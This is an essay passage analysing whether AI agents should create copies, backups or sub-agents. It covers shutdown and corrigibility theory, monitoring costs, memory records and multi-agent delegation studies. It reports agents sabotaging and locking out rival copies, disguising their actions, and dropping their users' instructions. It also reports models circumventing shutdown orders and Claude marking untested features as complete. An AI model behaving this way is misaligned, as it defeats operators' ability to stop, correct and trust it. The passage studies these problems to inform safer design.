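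Copies with the same goal can also fail because they know different things. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts each known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, but groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running on other models 17–36%. Although the members had no conflict of interest, they didn't bring out what each of them knew, or didn't give it enough weight.

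Agents working on the same kind of task can also behave differently. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems and only some of them cheated.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with conflicting instructions shows how badly things can go when identical models have incompatible goals. In each episode, three instances of the same model worked on separate virtual machines to rewrite the same server backend, which was on a fourth machine, in another programming language. The researchers gave each instance a different target language and didn't tell it about the other two. They observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model. Anthropic says a behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design.

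Instances of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, shut one another out and disguised what they were doing. Some recognised that their behaviour could harm real colleagues.

The researchers counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. The more capable Mythos models still often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. In some runs, an agent won by force, reversed its actions and then agreed to a truce.

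The researchers deliberately gave three agents incompatible goals, whereas a backup would normally have the same instruction as the original, so the results don't show how likely a backup is to diverge. They do show that sharing a model wasn't enough to make the agents treat one another as allies. Sharing a model is therefore not a sound reason for an agent to expect loyalty from its copy.

The truces are also a bigger problem for the copying argument than one would think from the 98% figure. In many successful episodes the agents cleaned up their hostile code and asked for a human to intervene, which is what an operator would want. In several Mythos 5 episodes they instead held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers conceded and gave up their users' instructions. A copy that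 can be talked out of its task this way is safer for other agents, but less certain to pursue the original's goal.

### The cost of keeping watch

Economists call a similar difficulty the *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as a company's owner, relies on an agent, such as a manager, whose interests may differ and whose work the principal can't fully observe. The owner pays for monitoring and still suffers any harm it doesn't prevent. When an AI agent makes a copy, it is in the owner's position and the copy is in the manager's.

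An exact copy with a carefully worded goal has no conflicting interest at the start, but the original still can't see everything the copy does. An improved successor may have different goals, and it may be so much better at the work that its creator can't tell good work from bad. Salib knew of only one earlier academic paper that formally investigated whether AIs would have an incentive to improve themselves, an economic model by Joshua Gans. Its two main assumptions are that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower AIs specialised in gaining power, and that it couldn't solve the alignment problem. Salib thought both were open to dispute.

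Suppose the copy in the task worth 100 has a 15% chance of diverging. Without monitoring, making the copy is a bad idea, because the expected gain is 13.6, while the expected damage is 15 and making the copy uses resources worth 5. A check that catches four out of five diverging copies before they do any harm reduces the expected damage to 3. The agent then comes out ahead by 5.6, minus the resources the check uses. If those are worth 6, the agent is better off without the copy.

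This assumes that the check always works as designed. If the original does the checking, the check stops when the original fails, which happens 20% of the time. The expected damage is then about 5.4 instead of 3, and the most the agent could give up for monitoring drops from 5.6 to 3.2. This is a particular weakness of backups, because they are needed when the original has failed and can't supervise them.

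People don't rely on direct supervision alone to keep a manager honest, because a dishonest manager also risks a damaged reputation or a lawsuit. Anthropic notes that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. A copy that ends after one task also has little to gain from a good record. Someone or something that remains available after the original stops, such as the operator's staff or a supervising program, therefore has to help monitor a backup. They could stop the copy as well as the original.

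## When the interruption is a human decision to stop the agent

In the task worth 100, the agent failed 20% of the time, and the calculation counted both disk errors and an operator's orders to stop as failures. A copy added 16 because it would carry on after either. Suppose 15 of those 20 percentage points are crashes and 5 are orders to stop. Then 12 of the 16 comes from surviving crashes and 4 from finishing a task that an authorized person has called off. Without those 4, the copy is still worth its price of 5. But if crashes make up less than 6.25 of the 20 points, the copy is worth its price only if it also defeats the operator's orders to stop.

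The continuity argument therefore leaves out the difference between an outage and an authorized shutdown. An operator may stop an agent because the task was a mistake or the agent is doing it badly. The task is then no longer worth 100 to the person who set it, although its value under the written goal is still 100.

### What the instructions have to settle

An agent can treat the two events differently only if its specification distinguishes them, which first requires stating whose stop orders count. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority over it, with a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. The developer, the company that deploys the agent, the operator and the user may all have some authority, and they may disagree. A sub-agent may also answer to the agent that started it. If it accepts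 stop orders only from that parent, nobody can stop it once the parent has crashed.

The specification also has to define whether a stop order covers only one process or also the agent's sub-agents, its standby copy and any scripts it has scheduled. This matters most for a standby copy that starts when the original stops responding, because that happens after both a crash and a deliberate shutdown. The operator's stop order therefore has to leave a record that the copy checks before it starts. If the copy can't read the record, staying off is the safer default, though some tasks will then go unfinished after ordinary crashes.

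The meaning of "stop" can be unclear. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that has begun to construct a building. Halting its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* asks for shutdown on request only in specified circumstances, because the right response may differ between situations.

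### Why an agent that accepts shutdown may build one that doesn't

Soares and his co-authors, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
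3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
4. It creates sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

"Corrigibility" combines two utility functions, U_N for the normal goal and U_S for shutting down properly, in an attempt to meet all five of its criteria. If an agent simply switches from U_N to U_S when someone presses the shutdown button, it has a reason to prevent the press whenever it expects more utility under U_N. If it expects more under U_S, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by deliberately doing harm to alarm its programmers.

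*Utility indifference*, a technique of Armstrong's, removes the difference between the two cases. After a first action a, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The correction f(a) makes the two cases equally valuable in expectation, so the agent won't give up any of its normal goal just to change the chance of a press. But it also removes any reason to build machines that stop. Suppose the agent on the building site is writing software to control its machinery. Software that stops the machines when the button is pressed takes slightly longer to write, so it scores 99 on the normal goal instead of 100. On the shutdown goal, machines that halt score 0 and machines that keep running score −1,000.

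| Software | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown score if somebody presses | Correction | Value if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines halt | 99 | 0 | +99 | 99 |
| Machines keep running | 100 | −1,000 | +1,100 | 100 |

The correction fully offsets the penalty, so the agent chooses the machines that can't be stopped. Soares and colleagues prove that it makes this choice however small the saving and however large the penalty. They doubted there was an easy repair, because the same correction keeps the agent from interfering with its own button. Armstrong's original version avoids this failure, but an agent that uses it acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

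Soares and colleagues also rejected the seemingly simpler option of adding a separate penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons, because the agent would still gain by finding something that does the same job but falls outside the penalty's definition. A designer also can't demand obedient sub-agents at all costs, because an agent with that instruction might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, much as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

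Later proposals solve part of this problem. The agents in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) avoid creating some kinds of unstoppable sub-agent, but they have no incentive to give a stop function to a sub-agent that makes only petrol car engines. The paper assumes that the parent agent will usually add one anyway, because a sub-agent is more useful if its parent can stop it and give it other work. That seems plausible, but it gives control to the parent, and people may need to stop a sub-agent when the parent disagrees. The paper also suggests making sure that components with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest on the market.

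*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies the agent's reward to penalize it for creating agents that don't accept correction, or whose own descendants don't. According to the paper, this doesn't affect performance as long as nobody requests a change. But the analysis assumes a known set of actions that create such agents, and that set would be hard to list for an agent that can write arbitrary code.

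### Thornley's neutral agents and what they create

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that the problem is hard even without the requirement about created agents. He proves three theorems about agents that meet some modest-looking conditions. Roughly, an agent that prefers the shutdown button pressed, or prefers it unpressed, will try to bring that about. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. And the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

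The result about patience poses a difficulty for anyone who wants an agent to look after a long task. Such an agent has to value outcomes far in the future, and that makes it more willing to sacrifice other things to avoid a shutdown.

Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents to be *neutral* about when people stop them. A neutral agent can prefer good work to bad work over the same length of time, but it has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. This lack of preference must be a *preferential gap*, which Thornley distinguishes from indifference because it can remain after a small improvement to one option. If the agent were exactly indifferent between running for one hour and for two, any small advantage would make it prefer one of them. Many people have a preferential gap between two careers, so adding a dollar to one salary doesn't settle the choice.

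In an online discussion, a reader asked Thornley what would stop a neutral agent from creating agents that resist shutdown. He agreed that it is hard to guarantee that it never would, but gave two reasons for optimism. First, a neutral agent can copy itself by copying a long list of numbers, and the copy will also be neutral. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, and it would face the alignment problem that Salib describes. Developers could also watch for that kind of training more easily than for every possible form of resistance. Second, a neutral agent won't give up anything to make early shutdown less likely, so it won't give up anything to hide what it is creating either.

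The reply works best for exact copies. A newly designed agent isn't necessarily neutral. An agent also may not have to design a new one, because it could start a sub-agent on another company's model, which requires no training and may be part of its normal work.

Even if an agent and its copies are all neutral about being stopped, stopping the agent may not stop the task. Suppose a neutral agent makes three copies because four agents work faster than one. If the operator stops the original, it complies, and each copy would comply with its own order. But nobody has ordered the copies to stop, so they continue the task. The operator needs a list of the running copies and an order that reaches all of them.

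### A theorem for agents that start other agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a formal model in which an agent's possible actions include starting a sub-agent. In each round, the agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's approval. It has five goals in strict order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The task reward is capped, and the goals' weights are far enough apart that it can't outweigh the safety goals.

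A real agent would learn these goals imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Theorem 3 limits the resulting damage. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible at any point in T rounds is at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and C gets smaller as the safety margins between the weights widen. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one round from now relative to the same reward now.

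The sum in brackets grows quickly with the number of rounds. When γ is one half, it is 1,023 for ten rounds and more than a million for twenty. Unless the errors are tiny, the bound soon exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since a probability is never above 1.

The safety margins must also be large compared with all the reward still to come. Nayebi notes in the proof that if the discount factor γ is one half or more, raising the weights isn't enough, and the designer must also cap the rewards. An agent with γ at one half gives a reward ten rounds away about a thousandth of its full weight, so it would hardly care whether a long task survived. The guarantee is therefore easiest to get for agents with the least reason to make a backup, which fits Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown.

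The theorem also assumes the inheritance that Soares and colleagues were trying to secure, because Nayebi defines starting a sub-agent as an action that gives the new agent its parent's values. This assumption is reasonable if the developer controls the only way to start a sub-agent. It doesn't cover an agent that finds another way, or an attacker who later overwrites the values. For the case of an attacker, Nayebi proves that no program can decide for every altered agent whether it will ever break the rules, though checking a fixed number of steps remains feasible.

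If an orchestrator and fifty sub-agents all follow the scheme and wait for approval, somebody has to approve the actions of fifty-one agents. The guarantee that the system does more good than harm also depends on a vigilant person who refuses any action that looks worse than stopping. In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi says the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

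### Permissions that run out

Ordinary engineering can stop created agents without relying on their goals. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. It was designed for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer with a ten-second lease can read its copy for ten seconds without asking the server, then has to renew the lease. If the server wants to change the file but can't reach the computer, it only has to wait for the lease to expire.

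The same method could apply to sub-agents. An operator could grant each one its computing time and passwords for ten seconds at a time, and stop it by not renewing them. The machines and services it uses should enforce the expiry, so that the sub-agent doesn't have to cooperate. Shorter leases stop it sooner but require more renewals. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, ten seconds was a good compromise, because it kept the server's load within 5% of what leases with no time limit would produce. Gray and Cheriton also warn that leases depend on clocks. If the holder's clock runs slow, it may keep using rights that have expired by the server's clock.

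If the parent renews its sub-agents' leases, they end soon after it does, whatever the cause. That suits ordinary sub-agents, but it would make a backup useless, because the backup would end just when it was needed. If a separate service under the operator's control renews the leases, the backup can outlive a crashed parent, and the operator can still end both by telling the service to stop renewing. The service then has to be reliable, because its failure would end every agent that depends on it.

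Working with NASA, Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey studied a similar default for swarms of small spacecraft. They modeled it on the programmed death of cells in the body. A craft would shut itself down unless it kept receiving a "stay alive" signal. Nobody would have to reach a faulty craft to stop it, but a healthy craft that lost radio contact would shut down too.

### Ability and motive

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models' success on the component skills of self-replication had risen sharply in controlled tests. It judged real-world success unlikely at that time, but today's leading models were released after that judgement.

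Such tests measure whether a model can copy itself when asked, not whether it has a reason to. Other tests measure how models respond to being stopped. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered further problems in 88–95% of runs. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 got around it in 2% of runs or fewer, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%.

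A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained why the model was being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace it. This suggests that much of the original behaviour came from unclear instructions, which gave the models a task to finish and no indication that the shutdown was more than an obstacle to it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) raises the concern that fixed scenarios like this one can leak into training data, so it instead places shutdown requests at different points in recordings of ordinary tasks.

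A model that keeps answering maths problems has kept itself running, but it hasn't created another agent. To test the motive for copying, researchers could warn some agents that their server may crash and others that their operator may stop them, then compare how many unrequested backups each group makes. Agents that respected the operator's decision would make backups only when warned of a crash, while agents that treated every interruption as a fault would make them in both cases.

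## Preserving knowledge: when a record is enough and when another agent is needed

A backup that takes over a task will repeat work unless it knows what the original had already found out. This could be another reason for an agent to create others, since a second agent with the same findings protects them from being lost if they exist in only one place. But the argument for copying also assumes that nothing using fewer resources would do the same job. That assumption is especially doubtful here, because a text file can outlast the agent that wrote it.

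### Where an agent's knowledge is

An agent that runs on a language model stores knowledge in three places. Its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold general knowledge, such as how to write Python. Its context window holds what it has read and worked out during the current run. Outside records, such as files, databases and logs, hold whatever the agent or its software has written down.

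Suppose an agent repairing a shop's website finds, after an hour of tests, that orders fail because two servers use different time zones. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so they don't include this finding. The context window disappears when the run ends, and the finding is lost unless the agent or its software saved it. If the agent wrote the finding to a file, it remains as long as the file does.

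Starting a second agent from the same weights therefore copies only the knowledge in the weights, which was not at risk. A fork also copies the finding, because it inherits the whole conversation, but that copy is in a context window that disappears when the fork's run ends. Weights can be lost too, if a developer deletes a retired model, but they are a file that can be stored without running the model.

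### How long-running agents keep their state

The method that changes least is *compaction*. When the context window fills up, the model replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. The model has to decide what to leave out before it knows what it will need. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of its hosted service for long-running agents, the agent can recover the removed messages only if some software has stored them. Irrational Exuberance, an engineering blog, describes a simple way to do this, by keeping the old window as a file where the agent can look up lost details.

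Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) reports that compaction wasn't enough for Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many context windows. The agent tended to attempt everything at once, run out of context partway through a feature and leave no notes, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would see that much of the site existed and declare the job done. No code had been lost, but the session had no record of what remained to be done.

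The engineers' solution was to have each session leave written records for the next:

1. The first session writes a list of more than 200 features and marks every one as failing. It also writes a progress file and a script that starts the application, and saves a first version of the code in Git, a system that keeps every saved version.
2. Each later session reads the progress file and the history of saved versions, then picks the most important unfinished feature from the list.
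3. It starts the application and tests the basic functions, in case the previous session left something broken.
4. It works on that one feature and marks it as passing only after careful testing.
5. It saves the code with a description of the change and updates the progress file.

Anthropic calls the first session and the later ones two different agents, but explains in a footnote that they differ only in their first instruction. In terms of memory, every session is a new agent, because it starts with no memory of the earlier ones. Knowledge passes from one session to the next through the files, so no two sessions have to run at the same time.

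The records can be wrong. Without explicit instructions, Claude often marked features as complete before testing them properly. The engineers therefore told later sessions to change only the pass marks in the list, and they stored it as JSON because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than a normal text document. AI Engineer (2026), describing this method, adds that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits.

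Each saved version of the code is also a checkpoint. If an agent breaks something, it can go back to a version that worked. An agent that saves once an hour and crashes at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, so frequent saving helps, as long as the agent doesn't save broken code.

Saved code shows what the agent did, but not necessarily what it tried and gave up. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends writing down failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. In Mishra-Sharma's project, Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang, and its results came within 1% of an established program's. The project had no comparison run without the notes, so the advice rests on experience rather than a measured effect.

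A *session log* doesn't depend on the agent's judgement about what to write down. In the first version of Anthropic's hosted service, everything ran inside one container, an isolated environment on a server, and if the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then split the system into a harness, a sandbox and a session. The *harness* is the loop that calls the model and passes on its requests to use tools. The *sandbox* is where the agent runs code and edits files. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and the harness can add to it but not change earlier entries. Because the log is stored outside the harness and the sandbox, a new harness can fetch it after a crash and continue from the last event. The agent can also reread part of the log, such as the events that led up to a particular action.

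The log of a long job can be much longer than any context window, so an agent starting a new session still has to choose which parts to read, and a good progress file can help. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a working version of this setup takes an evening to build with a short script and a JSON file, although making it secure and dependable for many users takes far more work.

### Jobs that a file can't do

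A file doesn't update itself when the facts change. If the shop moves its database to another server, every later session that relies on a note with the old address will look in the wrong place until someone corrects it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memories. Customers can let it make changes automatically or review them first. Harvey, a company that uses the service for legal work, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its own tests, but the announcement doesn't give the starting rate.

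Keeping a record current requires judgement, but only from time to time, and the original agent can often do the job itself while it is still working. This is a reason to schedule maintenance, not to run a second agent constantly.

A record is also useful only to a reader who can understand it. One of Mishra-Sharma's example entries describes a system of equations as "too stiff" for one method of solving it, which only helps a reader who knows what stiffness means in mathematics. But that reader doesn't have to exist when the agent writes the note, because the operator can start any sufficiently capable model when one is needed. An agent that wants its findings to remain useful therefore has more reason to write them down clearly than to create a reader in advance.

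A second agent is most useful when knowledge has to be used immediately. Suppose an agent watching a payment system has learned to recognise a thief who is emptying one account every 20 seconds. The agent crashes, and its replacement needs two minutes to start and read the log. The thief empties six more accounts in that time, whereas a second agent that had followed events from the start could have taken over immediately. This case is weaker when replacements start faster. When Anthropic stopped making every session wait for its own container, the median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

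Anyone with access to a file can delete or alter it, but access controls and extra copies protect it using fewer resources than an agent would. If each of three stored copies has a 1% chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. An agent guarding the file would also have to allow legitimate deletions. An agent that protects a record from its own operator makes the same mistake as one that treats an authorised shutdown as a crash.

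### What a handoff leaves out

When one agent continues another's work, it usually has only what the first one wrote down. In a follow-up to its work on long-running agents, Anthropic compares compaction with a *context reset*, which clears the context window and starts a new agent with a written account of the current state and next steps. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early when it seemed to be near its context limit. Resets fixed this and compaction didn't, but resets added delay, used more tokens and made the software more complicated. The new agent also depended on the written account being complete.

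Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the engineers could drop the resets and run the whole job in one session. They had been creating new agents to work around a weakness in one model. If they had only wanted to preserve knowledge, they would have had a reason not to create new agents, since every reset risked leaving something out.

Handoffs between specialists often leave out the reasons for a decision. If one agent writes a feature and another writes its tests, the second works without the first's reasons for building it that way. Anthropic compares this to the "telephone game", in which a whispered message gets less accurate each time it is passed on. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the sub-agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic advises having the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, and dividing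 work only where each part needs little of the other's context.

The losses compound if every agent relies on the previous agent's summary. Suppose each handoff passes on 90% of the details that matter. After five handoffs, only 59% are left. If the last agent instead read the original log and missed 10% of those details, it would still have 90%. A shared record is therefore better than a chain of summaries, even if every agent misses part of it.

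Agents can also agree on the details before they start. In the same follow-up, one agent wrote the code and another evaluated it, and before each stage they agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for a video game's level editor had 27 criteria. This works if both agents know which details they need to settle, but they don't always know.

### Facts spread over four agents

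Agents can fail to use what they collectively know even when none of them has failed and all of them can talk to one another. In Anthropic's August 2026 test, four agents discussed a choice between two options and then voted. The facts known to all four pointed to the worse option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running on the other models 17–36%, compared with nearly 100% for one agent with all the facts.

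The weaker groups picked the better option less than half the time, so they would have done better by ignoring the evidence and tossing a coin. Anthropic points out that discussion in human groups also settles on what everyone already knows, and that members either never mention what only they know or don't press it once the others seem to agree.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports a similar gap across 65 tasks and 15 models. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. In one task, agents choose among three destinations, one of them across a bridge. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream will release water in a minute. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so neither agent can easily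 tell that its fact matters.

To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to reason with them, Li and colleagues changed how two of the models communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| How the agents shared facts | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
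| Two rounds in which each agent gives one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favourite, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could reason well enough once they had the facts. For GPT-4.1, adding an agent to keep a summary helped much less than getting the existing agents to state what they knew, since a summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned. An instruction to share all information wasn't enough either. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 46.7% in a separate trial on three tasks.

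Discussion seemed to help less in larger groups. With GPT-4.1, it improved accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. This evidence is weaker because the groups of seven did only five tasks, which were different from those the groups of three did.

The two studies differ on whether better models solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Anthropic found that groups of more capable models did better, and Mythos 5 is newer than any model Li and colleagues tested, so some of the problem may be going away. Both studies used tasks in which the facts every agent knows point to the wrong answer. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary work, where those shared facts are usually a better guide.

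### Replicating knowledge and scattering it

Reliability therefore depends heavily on whether the agents have the same knowledge or different parts of it. Suppose a decision depends on four facts, and each of four agents is available 95% of the time. If each agent has one of the facts, the agents are in series, so all four have to be available, which happens about 81% of the time. If each has all four facts, they are in parallel, so one is enough, and all four are unavailable only once in 160,000 times. The 81% also assumes that every agent mentions its fact, which the groups in these tests often failed to do.

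Replication also helps catch false information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might be unreliable. The agent could detect the lies only because the reports partly overlapped, so that a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

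This protection depends on the scouts having separate views of the same facts. Copying a record protects it from loss but doesn't correct mistakes in it. If an agent writes a mistaken note and the software stores it on ten disks, all ten copies will contain the same mistake, and the agent in the next session will have no reason to doubt it.

Giving every agent all the facts also fills their context windows, which designers often use sub-agents to avoid. It is usually better to keep the facts in one shared, durable record with backups, where each agent reads the parts it needs. But an agent can look up a fact only if it realises that the fact might matter, and in the bridge task neither agent had much reason to ask about the other's facts. When a decision depends on all the facts together, it may be safest for the agents to gather them separately and then give the whole record to one agent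 to decide.

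## Delegation: why current systems divide work among sub-agents

Most current systems use sub-agents roughly to gather material separately for one agent that decides. Their builders rarely mention backup as a reason. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers, gives the same three reasons for using sub-agents as Anthropic's general advice, and backup isn't one of them. Anthropic's comparison of coordination patterns mentions a single point of failure in only one of the six situations it lists. For most uses, it recommends starting with an orchestrator and sub-agents, which is an arrangement with a single point of failure.

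According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro run several instances on the same task, and Epoch lists reliability among the benefits of parallel work. But the extra instances are meant to improve the answer, and they would normally start and finish together, so none serves as a backup for another.

### Three reasons and their price

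Anthropic's first reason is to protect context, as in the order-lookup example. According to its guide to building multi-agent systems, this works best when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and when it is clear what the sub-agent should return.

The second reason is parallel work, which Anthropic values more for thoroughness than for speed. Several agents can search more material than one, but they also do so much more computation that the whole job often takes longer than it would with a single agent. Anthropic reports that running agents in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, but that figure compares its research system with an earlier version that did the same kind of work one step at a time. A single agent may still finish sooner because it does less work.

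The third reason to delegate is specialisation. An agent with 20 or more tools often picks the wrong one. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has over 40 tools for three business platforms and confuses similar operations on different platforms. Giving each platform its own agent fixes this, but the orchestrator then has to send every request to the right specialist. Specialists also help when roles need conflicting instructions, such as being patient in support and critical in code review.

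Two of these reasons can be addressed without a second agent. Compaction lets one agent work for much longer before its context fills up. Anthropic also offers a tool that looks up other tools when the agent needs them, which can reduce token use by up to 85% and makes the agent better at choosing the right tool. Anthropic suggests trying this before adding agents, and expects the point at which one agent is no longer enough to change as models improve.

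A multi-agent system typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because each agent needs its own context and the agents exchange messages and summarise their results for one another. Each added agent can also fail and has its own instructions to maintain. Anthropic has seen teams spend months building an elaborate multi-agent system, then get the same results by improving a single agent's prompt. This account is more credible because Anthropic charges by the token, so discouraging unnecessary agents goes against its short-term interest.

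Suppose a task is worth 100 and one agent completes it 80% of the time, using tokens that cost 2. A team's tokens would cost 6 to 20, so to justify the extra cost, the team would have to raise the success rate by 4 to 18 percentage points, to between 84% and 98%.

A system could also use the same tokens for redundancy. Three independent attempts by the single agent would use three times as many tokens as one attempt, and all three would fail only 0.8% of the time. If there is a way to recognise a good result, delegation has to outperform repeated attempts to be worthwhile. Delegation is more attractive when one agent would fail every time for the same reason, for example because the material doesn't fit in its context window.

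### A research system that does better by using more tokens

Anthropic's research system is the best-known case for using a team of agents. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team in which Claude Opus 4 led sub-agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

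The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. They could have risen from 10% to 19%, or from 40% to 76%. Anthropic also used its own test, which covered the kind of question the system was designed for.

The two sides of the comparison probably didn't use the same number of tokens either. By Anthropic's count, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 80% figure is a correlation, but it suggests that dividing the work is largely a way to use more tokens than one context window allows. A better model can also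 improve results, and replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Anthropic limits its claim about sub-agents to tasks that are valuable enough to justify the tokens used and easy to split into parts that can run in parallel. In June 2025, it considered most programming a poor fit because the parts depend on one another and agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time.

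### One budget for every structure

A fairer test of dividing the work would give one agent and a team the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for 260 combinations of model, task set and structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, and they kept the tools, prompts and total token budget the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

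- In an *independent* team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk to one another.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst team.

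| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
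| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all the teams and task sets, the average change was −0.3%, so a builder who knew nothing about the task would have had no reason to expect a team to do better.

The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations, without waiting for one another.

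Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The financial, planning and software results fit this rule, but decentralised teams gained slightly on office work, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. Teams do well on tasks where one agent does well, and this unsurprising result holds up best in the paper's checks. The evidence that extra agents help less on those tasks was only suggestive after correction for testing many effects at once. Better support comes from the software and command-line tasks, where the rule held in 15 of 16 cases, though each case rested on only 20 tasks.

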